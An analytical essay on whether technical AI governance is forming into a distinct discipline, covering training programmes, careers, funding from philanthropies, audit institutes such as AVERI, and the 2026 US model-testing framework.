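MATS also reports that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. A rotating exchange would predict that most alumni return to their old fields, but if that figure is right, most did not. The figure doesn't show how many work on governance, though, and people who want a career in AI safety are more likely to apply to MATS.

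### Doctorates at Oxford

Oxford appears to be the only university with doctoral funding named for the field. The University of Oxford (2026) advertised its Technical AI Governance studentships in January. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Technical AI Governance Programme* calls them "first-of-their-kind" and says that training in this area has been chronically underdeveloped. The Initiative hosts the programme jointly with the university's engineering department.

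AIMS CDT's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship*, an advertisement from Oxford's doctoral training centre for autonomous machines, describes such a doctorate in the most detail. The studentship was due to start in October 2026, supervised by Michael Osborne and Robert Trager, who had both helped to organise the 2025 workshop. The student would work on problems such as verifying how a developer trained a model and letting outsiders audit an AI system without breaching privacy.

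In the advertisement, the supervisors name the 2024 list of open problems as the project's starting point, and one expected result is a larger taxonomy of the field's challenges. Because it names the list explicitly, the advertisement is better evidence that the list influences research than the workshops' choice of subjects is.

Applicants needed a good first degree in computer science, engineering, physics, mathematics, statistics or a related subject, but they did not need a master's. Someone who went straight from a first degree into this project would get their first serious research training in technical AI governance, which would make them close to a native practitioner. They would finish in 2030 if they took the full four years.

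A law graduate could not easily follow the same path. According to the advertisement, applicants should also be interested in some of the centre's four themes: machine learning, robotics and vision, cyber-physical systems, and control and verification. The policy element lies in the choice of project and a supervisor from the Initiative. The result would be a hybrid researcher, but a technical department would have selected that person by its usual standards.

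Most of the academics on Oxford's programme also became known for work in other fields. Alessandro Abate is a professor of verification and control, and Philip Torr holds a chair in computer vision and machine learning. Fazl Barez leads the engineering department's Technical Safety and Governance Lab. The courses listed on his University of Oxford page, *Fazl Barez*, are on AI safety and alignment, and on interpretability. Students probably learn governance from their supervisors and each other.

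The programme lists eight doctoral affiliates, and at least three of them also mentor at MATS: Baker, Ben Bucknall and Aidan O'Gara. O'Gara, who is working towards a doctorate in engineering and co-wrote the 2025 research agenda on mechanisms built into chips, leads a stream whose focus is "Technical AI Governance", according to MATS's *Aidan O'Gara*. So doctoral students are already training newcomers under the field's name. Established disciplines usually leave this training to people with more experience, but a new discipline has few of them.

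### Jobs and named teams

Lisa Thiergart founded MIRI's Technical Governance Team in February 2024, according to MIRI's *Lisa Thiergart*, a few months before the list of open problems came out. She had studied computer science and helped to develop activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals. Lisa Soder was acting head of technical AI governance at the think tank interface, and Barez is the Oxford initiative's "Technical AI Governance Lead". GovAI has no team with this name, but according to its *Research Scholar*, past scholars used the one-year post to help define the field.

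The training an employer requires for a job shows whether it recognises the subject as a discipline, while the job title shows only that it recognises the subject. Three Oxford posts from autumn 2026 provide evidence of this training, one from the University of Oxford's *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026) and two from the Oxford Martin School's *Vacancies*.

| Post | Contract | Salary | Training or expertise wanted |
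|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher, Technical AI Governance programme | One year, perhaps extended by another | £49,119–£58,265 | Doctorate in machine learning, computer science or a closely related field |
| Postdoctoral researcher in AI verification | Two years | £40,178–£48,700 | Doctoral-level expertise in a technical area of AI; policy experience desirable |
| Senior postdoctoral researcher in AI verification | Two years | £50,067–£59,396 | Advanced technical expertise in AI |

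None of the three advertisements requires training in technical AI governance, which hardly anyone could have had in 2026. The first does not require policy experience either, although the post belongs to the Technical AI Governance programme. The work is on how to evaluate AI systems that continue to learn, and a machine-learning laboratory could have advertised much the same job.

The same advertisement calls for a strong publication record at the main machine-learning conferences or at established AI safety venues and workshops, so a governance researcher's workshop papers might count. Informal enquiries go to Barez, so someone in the field presumably has a say in the appointment. In Jacobs's terms, the field has gained some influence over hiring at Oxford, but it still recruits people with credentials from another discipline.

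### Thirteen careers

The field's organisers and leading authors are few enough to follow individually. The sample below has 13 people: the two lead authors on the list of open problems, the eight organisers of the 2025 workshop, the two named organisers of the 2026 workshop, and the four lead authors on MIRI's six papers at that workshop. Several belong to more than one group. The details come from institutional profiles and event programmes, and from one personal website.

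Anka Reuel is a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford and a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center (Belfer Center, *Anka Reuel*). Ben Bucknall studied mathematics and then computational science (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Ben Bucknall*). He was a research scholar at GovAI and a technical adviser at AISI until recently, and his doctoral research in engineering focuses on technical AI governance (MATS, *Benjamin Bucknall*).

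Soder has moved between employers the most. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile page, *Lisa Soder*, lists a master's from the London School of Economics on technology regulation and competition law, then work at Boston Consulting Group and a health charity in Ethiopia. Soder also held fellowships at GovAI and RAND, worked at interface and visited Stanford before taking a job at the European AI Office, where Soder works now.

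Kevin Wei, the other organiser in 2026, has a first degree in mathematics and statistics, a master's in machine learning and a law degree from Harvard. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Kevin Wei* lists earlier jobs at a cloud company, RAND and AISI, and GovAI's page of the same title lists GovAI as his current employer.

The others whose training is on record came from machine learning. Barez has a doctorate in artificial intelligence and worked at Amazon and Huawei, according to *Fazl Barez*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Siddharth Swaroop took an engineering degree and then a doctorate, according to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's page *Siddharth Swaroop*, and his own website, also titled *Siddharth Swaroop*, lists his post as a machine-learning fellowship at Harvard. Carlos Mougan held a research fellowship at Southampton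 and published on machine learning, according to the University of Southampton's *Mr Carlos Mougan Navarro*. EurIPS listed him as a speaker from the EU AI Office in 2025.

| Person | First research training | Latest listed employer | Kinds of employer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuel | Computer science | Stanford (doctoral student) | University |
| Bucknall | Mathematics and computational science | Oxford (doctoral student) | Nonprofit, government, university |
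| Soder | Technology regulation and competition law | EU AI Office | Company, nonprofit, university, government |
| Wei | Machine learning and law | GovAI | Company, nonprofit, government |
| Barez | Artificial intelligence | Oxford | Company, nonprofit, university |
| Swaroop | Engineering and machine learning | Harvard | University |
| Mougan | Machine learning | EU AI Office | University, government |
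| Osborne, Trager | Not listed | Oxford | Not listed |
| Barnett, Cankaya, Rahman, Scher | Not listed | MIRI | Not listed |

Six of the 13 people work mainly at universities, five at nonprofits and two in government. None works mainly for a company. Of the seven whose career history is known, five have worked for more than one kind of employer, and four have worked for or advised a government. Six of the seven had early technical training. None began in technical AI governance, although Bucknall would count as having begun there if the test were the subject of a first doctorate.

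These totals are weak evidence because the sample is small and comes from the core of the field, and four of the 13 people work for one institute. Some profiles are undated, so people may have changed jobs. It is also unsurprising that a field's founders did not start in it. The MIRI researchers wrote more recently and might include someone who did, but details of their training are missing.

### How often departments hire outsiders

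Established disciplines also hire people trained in other fields, so outside training counts less against treating technical AI governance as a discipline. *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, by Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore, covers 107,039 academics in permanent or tenure-track posts at American universities that award doctorates. It compares the field of each person's doctorate with the field of the department that hired them between 2011 and 2023. When departments were sorted into 116 fields, 37% of the academics had changed fields. With only ten broad groups, such as engineering and the social sciences, the figure was 17%.

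The share that a field hires from outside varies enormously:

| Field | Academics with a doctorate from another field |
|---|---|
| International affairs | 96% |
| Information science | 70% |
| Computer science | 28% |
| Mathematics | 24% |
| Philosophy | 23% |
| Economics | 22% |

As Jacobs observed, departments mostly hire people trained in their own discipline, but international affairs has departments, students and permanent posts even though almost none of its academics trained in the field. A field can therefore last a long time with academics trained elsewhere. International affairs would still fail the test of a creole, because its academics would have learned to do research in political science, economics or law.

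All seven people in the sample whose training is known were trained outside technical AI governance. Even if they had been a random sample, seven out of seven would be compatible with a true share as low as 59%, so we cannot tell from this result whether the field differs from information science. The comparison is also rough because two of the seven are still students and most have never held a tenure-track post.

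Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore found that smaller fields tend to hire more outsiders and send more of their graduates elsewhere. A field as small as technical AI governance would be expected to do both, whether or not it was becoming a discipline.

Their most useful finding is that 77.5% of people who changed fields kept working on the same kind of topic. The researchers used a language model to classify 22.5 million publications by subject, then compared each person's papers from before and after the first tenure-track job. The largest group of those who changed fields, 42.9%, had already been publishing on the new department's subjects before it hired them, though their doctorates were in another field. Only 13.1% moved from the subjects of their old field to those of the new one.

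A degree title is a poor guide to whether someone trained in technical AI governance itself. Bucknall and O'Gara will have doctorates in engineering science, so a count of degrees would record both as engineers even if they had spent years on nothing but governance. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a student funded by a governance programme may do ordinary machine-learning research. To tell the difference, one would have to read the thesis and see which methods the student learned and whose standards the examiners applied.

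People who changed fields took about 1.8 years longer to get a tenure-track job than those who did not. Technical AI governance has no departments of its own, so a doctoral student in the field who wants an academic career may have to accept that delay or present the work as engineering or political science. Government offices and institutes can hire sooner, which may be one reason so much of the field is outside universities.

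### What movement can show

A rotating exchange between machine learning and policy would produce frequent moves between employers. Abate went from verification and control to advising a regulator. He will support the AI Office's scientific assessment of general-purpose models, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. If he later returns full-time to control theory, both sides will have gained something without needing a separate field. Swaroop helped to organise a governance workshop but describes himself as a machine-learning researcher.

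People can change employers without changing fields. Soder worked on auditing and accountability at interface and now works on best practices for developers of advanced AI at the EU AI Office. Wei studied the evaluation of AI systems while working at several organisations, and RAND describes Wei's research agenda as mainly technical AI governance and AI law. Oxford Martin School's *Ben Bucknall*, from his time at GovAI, and the later profile of him as a doctoral student describe his research interests in the same words. This suggests that his interests stayed the same, though the later profile may simply have reused the earlier text.

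These people have also moved among a few organisations that do AI governance instead of going back to machine-learning laboratories or law faculties. Bucknall, Soder and Wei have all spent time at GovAI, and Soder, Wei and Barez at RAND. Bucknall and Wei both worked with AISI.

Short contracts explain some of the movement. GovAI's scholars must leave after 12 months, and its *Research Fellow* post lasts two years with possible renewal. The Oxford posts last one or two years. People on such contracts will change employers often, however strongly they identify with the field.

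Where people choose to go next is more telling. Thiergart left MIRI, became a senior director at another institute and then founded SL5, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*. SL5 works on AI data centres that could withstand attacks by nation states. This move could count as a departure for computer security, or as further work on a problem that the 2024 list includes under the security of models and compute. Thiergart's old team kept its name and subject.

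## Who pays for the work and who uses it

Philanthropists who worry about an AI catastrophe pay for much of the work in technical AI governance. MIRI's Technical Governance Team, for example, continued after its founder left, but it could not last long without donors. The intended users of the work are mostly governments and AI companies, and some of them, such as the inspectors of a future treaty, do not exist yet.

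### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, treated technical AI governance as a subject in its own right in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. It listed the field first among six areas, with compute governance and model evaluations among the examples. A new grantee would typically get between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years. The money could come from Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's partner organisation, or from more than 20 other donors. The call set no overall budget. Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million on a separate call for technical AI safety, according to the grants directory Granted AI.

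Applicants to the governance call had to show that their work might help prevent a global catastrophe. Developing a better test for an AI agent that screens people for benefits would fit the 2024 definition of technical AI governance, but would probably have been ineligible. Funders can also influence a technology's design. In *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, the funders strongly favour designs that verify or enforce rules locally. They want a chip built for export control to reveal its country but not its exact location. Many researchers would want the same, but a funder who sets many such terms moves an exchange towards what Collins and colleagues call an enforced zone.

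The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had a single donor for its 2025 round, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants. JuanGarcia, who sorted the recipients by cause in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, put the share for AI at 86%. Eight of the recipients do, teach or host technical AI governance:

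| Organisation | Recommended in 2025 | Part conditional on other donations |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | $22,000 |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | $719,000 |
| GovAI | $756,000 | $696,000 |
| IAPS | $572,000 | $300,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $428,000 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 | None |
| MATS | $289,000 | None |
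| **Total** | **$6,024,000** | **$3,557,000** |

The conditional part consists of matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only as other people give. To collect its full pledge, MIRI has to raise $1.39 million elsewhere if Tallinn matches donations one to one, or $464,000 if he gives three dollars for every dollar raised. SFF introduced the pledges partly to make its grantees less dependent on it. Matching pledges make up 59% of the money for these eight organisations, compared with 28% of the whole round. The grants are mostly for general support, so some of the money pays for work outside governance.

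SFF's evaluators come from much the same circle as its applicants. Two of the six on its main track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. All but $46,000 of MIRI's recommended grant came from a different track, where Mowshowitz, the commentator on Anthropic's tests, was one of three evaluators. Tallinn could adjust the final amounts. Evaluators this close to the field can tell a good proposal from a fashionable one, but they may share the applicants' blind spots.

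Some hardware research has had dedicated funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a $4.1 million round, slightly larger than planned, to show that FlexHEG chips were feasible and bring them closer to use. Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson paid for it. The British government's research agency ARIA also commissioned a three-part report on these chips, in which Petrie and Aarne's *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II* (2025) covers the technical options. The British government also pays for AISI's evaluators.

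There appears to be no reliable total for the field's funding, so the philanthropic share is hard to calculate. As a rough check, five of the 13 organisers and lead authors whose careers were traced above work at MIRI or GovAI, and four work at Oxford, whose AI Governance Initiative is also on Tallinn's list. Up to nine of the 13 work at institutions that one donor, Tallinn, helps to fund. This count overstates their dependence on him, because $311,000 would cover only a few Oxford salaries and the university has other income, although MIRI and GovAI have no university to support them.

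### What the clients want

European regulators need outside tests and standards for judging them. Under the EU's code of practice, companies whose models could pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The standards are late. The European committee responsible for them began work in 2021, and by March 2026 there were proposals to delay the obligations until late 2027. According to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, Ze Shen Chin of the AI Standards Lab told the Washington conference that committees have to balance consensus, strength, detail and speed, and that formal standards tend to be slow. Chin's organisation shared a $328,000 grant recommendation in SFF's 2025 round, so private money was supporting expertise that European regulators needed.

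The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, wants to test models before their release. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

CAISI also compares American and Chinese models. It found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, significantly weaker at software engineering than Claude Opus 4.6. It used its own benchmark to avoid tasks the models might have seen in training. CAISI reports overall ability on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead would solve it about 91% of the time.

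AI companies need outside reviews to reassure other businesses. Kahn describes how a large customer might require an audit before buying a model, or an insurer before covering losses from its failure. Shareholders in a publicly traded AI company could sue if a risk it neglected made the share price fall sharply. All of these groups want to know whether they can rely on a company's safety claims, which is a narrower question than whether AI is safe.

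States that might sign an agreement to limit AI are the most speculative clients. They would need verification methods that work between rivals, but they have not yet agreed on what to verify. The third part of ARIA's report deals with treaties, so at least one government body has paid for work that such states could use.

### A new institute for auditing

Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 paper on checkable claims, left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years there. In 2025 he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026. AVERI wants independent auditors to examine every leading AI developer, using confidential information about the developer's systems and practices.

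AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years, or about $464,000 per person per year, including costs other than salaries. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage names six colleagues and a varied group of funders, including Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer. No donor provides most of the money. The insurer has a direct use for the work, since auditors could check whether its customers meet the standards it writes.

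Brundage and more than 30 other researchers proposed four levels of assurance. Level 1 resembles the limited outside testing that companies already allow, and Level 4 is meant to be strong enough for an international treaty. An auditor at Level 4 would need methods from both model evaluation and data-centre verification, two areas that are otherwise moving into separate workshops.

AVERI plans pilot audits but does not want to become a large auditing firm. It helped to write a first standard for evaluators, AEF-1, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard". A better one would have to settle practical matters, such as when auditors may see how a company trained a model and whether they should work on the company's own laptops. AVERI's staff also build tools, such as Sean McGregor's BenchRisk, which rates the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could use it to vouch for a company's private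 tests without publishing them.

Few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge to do such audits. Brundage proposes building "dream teams" from an accounting firm, a cybersecurity company, an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. This is a clear example of the exchange model, because each member brings a skill from another profession. It may be the quickest way to start, but a field that trained its own auditors would not have to assemble such a team for every audit.

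### The American framework of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order in response. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for two things within 60 days.

One was a classified way to measure models' hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary arrangement in which a developer could ask the government whether its model was covered, then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. Developers and officials would choose those partners together. The order ruled out mandatory licensing.

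The technical task was therefore to build a benchmark and choose a threshold. The order gave the job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The NSA's director decides which models are covered. NIST, whose staff at CAISI already tested models, had only a consulting role. Defense One (2026) reported in August that the NSA was helping to carry out the order.

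The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order relied on existing budgets and did not make clear which organisations should do technical work such as benchmarking. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, complained in June that the government had not hired the necessary experts and was using an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Khan spoke before the framework was finished, so the criticism applies only to the early decisions.

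Those decisions were the most consequential. On 12 June, with seven weeks left to build the benchmark, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that OpenAI had approval for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, since companies have seen what can happen to a model the government objects to. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that one administration can make such decisions in secret and without clear rules.

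The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but it did not release the document, the test metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) found that the large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. A small developer could not tell whether the rules applied to its model.

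The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. It received 132 pages in September, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's cyber office later refused to hand over key documents.

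It is also unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. This matters for AISI, which relies on early access to American models. AISI did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so any restriction was evidently not absolute.

Keeping test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. That reason does not apply to the threshold, the procedure or the list of agencies involved. If outsiders knew these, they could judge whether the test measures what officials need to know. At present only the participants can do so, and the companies among them have a stake in the outcome.

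### Dependence on access

Outside reviewers, such as METR at Anthropic, usually see only what a company decides to show them. Brundage told Kahn that AI companies largely write their own rules and that nobody forces them to work with outside experts. A reviewer who publishes a harsh report may worry about not being invited back, even if the company makes no threat.

AVERI has ties to the industry too. Current and former employees of AI companies have donated to it, though AVERI says none were executives. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models. Brundage prefers these ties to auditing from a distance, because an auditor without confidential information can only repeat what the company has published. The offers come from five competitors, so AVERI could lose one offer and still work with the other companies.

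Accounting firms have the same conflict of interest, since the companies they audit pay them. After the Enron scandal, the United States created a board to inspect the auditors. Brundage wants a similar body for AI that could impose fines or withdraw an auditor's accreditation, along with legal protection for auditors who find something a company dislikes. Auditors would still depend on the companies that pay them, but they would also have to worry about penalties from this body.

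Companies also compete for auditors. In April 2026 the law professor Alan Rozenshtein interviewed Brundage for the legal publication Lawfare (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*). They discussed why audits should cover whole companies as well as single models. Lawfare now lists Rozenshtein as a member of Anthropic's technical staff.

Governments have more power, but CAISI's agreements are voluntary as well. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other leading developers and did not require anyone to publish results. The export controls of June 2026 were a much stronger tool than any auditor has. They got a model withdrawn, but this does not ensure that it is well tested.

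### Advocacy and neutrality

MIRI both campaigns for a halt and designs ways to verify one. It is hard to win support for a halt that nobody can verify, so MIRI has a motive to make verification look easier than it is. MIRI addresses this partly by separating the two jobs, presenting Scher's survey of verification methods as an analysis made "without recommending specific restrictions".

The results are a better defence. Rahman looked for ways to evade MIRI's own proposed agreement and found them, which makes a halt look difficult, though it also supports MIRI's case for stricter controls. Barnett's warning about delay is harder to separate from MIRI's politics, because it depends on forecasts and suits an organisation that wants urgent action.

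The neutrality of Reuel and colleagues on policy is useful because governments with opposed aims could use the same tools. A state that rejects a halt might distrust even a sound inspection method if it came from MIRI. But even when researchers are neutral about policy, someone has to choose which problems they work on. Coefficient Giving calls itself nonpartisan and welcomes applicants from across the political spectrum, yet it funds only work on catastrophic risk.

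AVERI takes no side on how dangerous AI is, but it lobbies for outside audits, including through insurance and government purchasing rules. Brundage argues that these audits make sense whether AI is an ordinary technology like electricity or something far more dangerous. To support this, Brundage asked several AI systems to score how much outside scrutiny different technologies receive, and AI came out far behind. Brundage rightly warns readers not to take the details too seriously, since the scores are rough guesses by AI models.

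Advocates and neutral researchers in this field attend the same workshops and have not split into hostile groups. Tallinn's 2025 list includes both MIRI and organisations that do not campaign for a halt.

### Losing a patron

The US government's testing of AI continued after a change of president, though in a different form. Under Trump, the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift in emphasis from safety, such as making AI reflect human values, to protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

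In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The work could continue in private, but other researchers could no longer correct or build on it. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argued the same month that public findings help future researchers. A government office can thus keep its staff and budget while contributing much less to a shared field.

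Private funders also change their plans. Coefficient Giving had hoped to keep its AI governance funding call open indefinitely, but closed it so that staff could look for important gaps themselves. Because it expected its total spending on AI governance to grow in 2026, the change is hardest on newcomers, who can no longer apply through the call and may not know anyone at the foundation.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's spending varies a good deal from year to year. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists rounds totalling $42.3 million for 2023 (including $9.6 million organised by another grantmaker), $24.0 million for 2024 and $34.9 million for 2025. An institute can plan for a bad year if it has savings, but it will hesitate to offer permanent posts.

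Some of the work has customers who would pay for it anyway. Companies test their models in order to sell them, and export officials want to find smuggled chips. Dominic Rizzo of the hardware firm zeroRISC told the Washington conference that chips that prove what software a machine is running are already in Chromebooks and data centres. He expects demand to grow because of new AI data centres and a move to stronger encryption by 2030. zeroRISC has a commercial interest in that forecast, but the existing products show that the market does not depend on AI governance.

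Treaty verification is the area most exposed to a loss of philanthropic funding, because its main customers would be governments, and none has yet agreed to buy it. It has some other support, including ARIA's commission and the government-funded red team at Lucid Computing's test site. If philanthropists stopped funding it before a treaty became likely, many of its researchers would probably have to find other work, mostly in machine learning or computer security.
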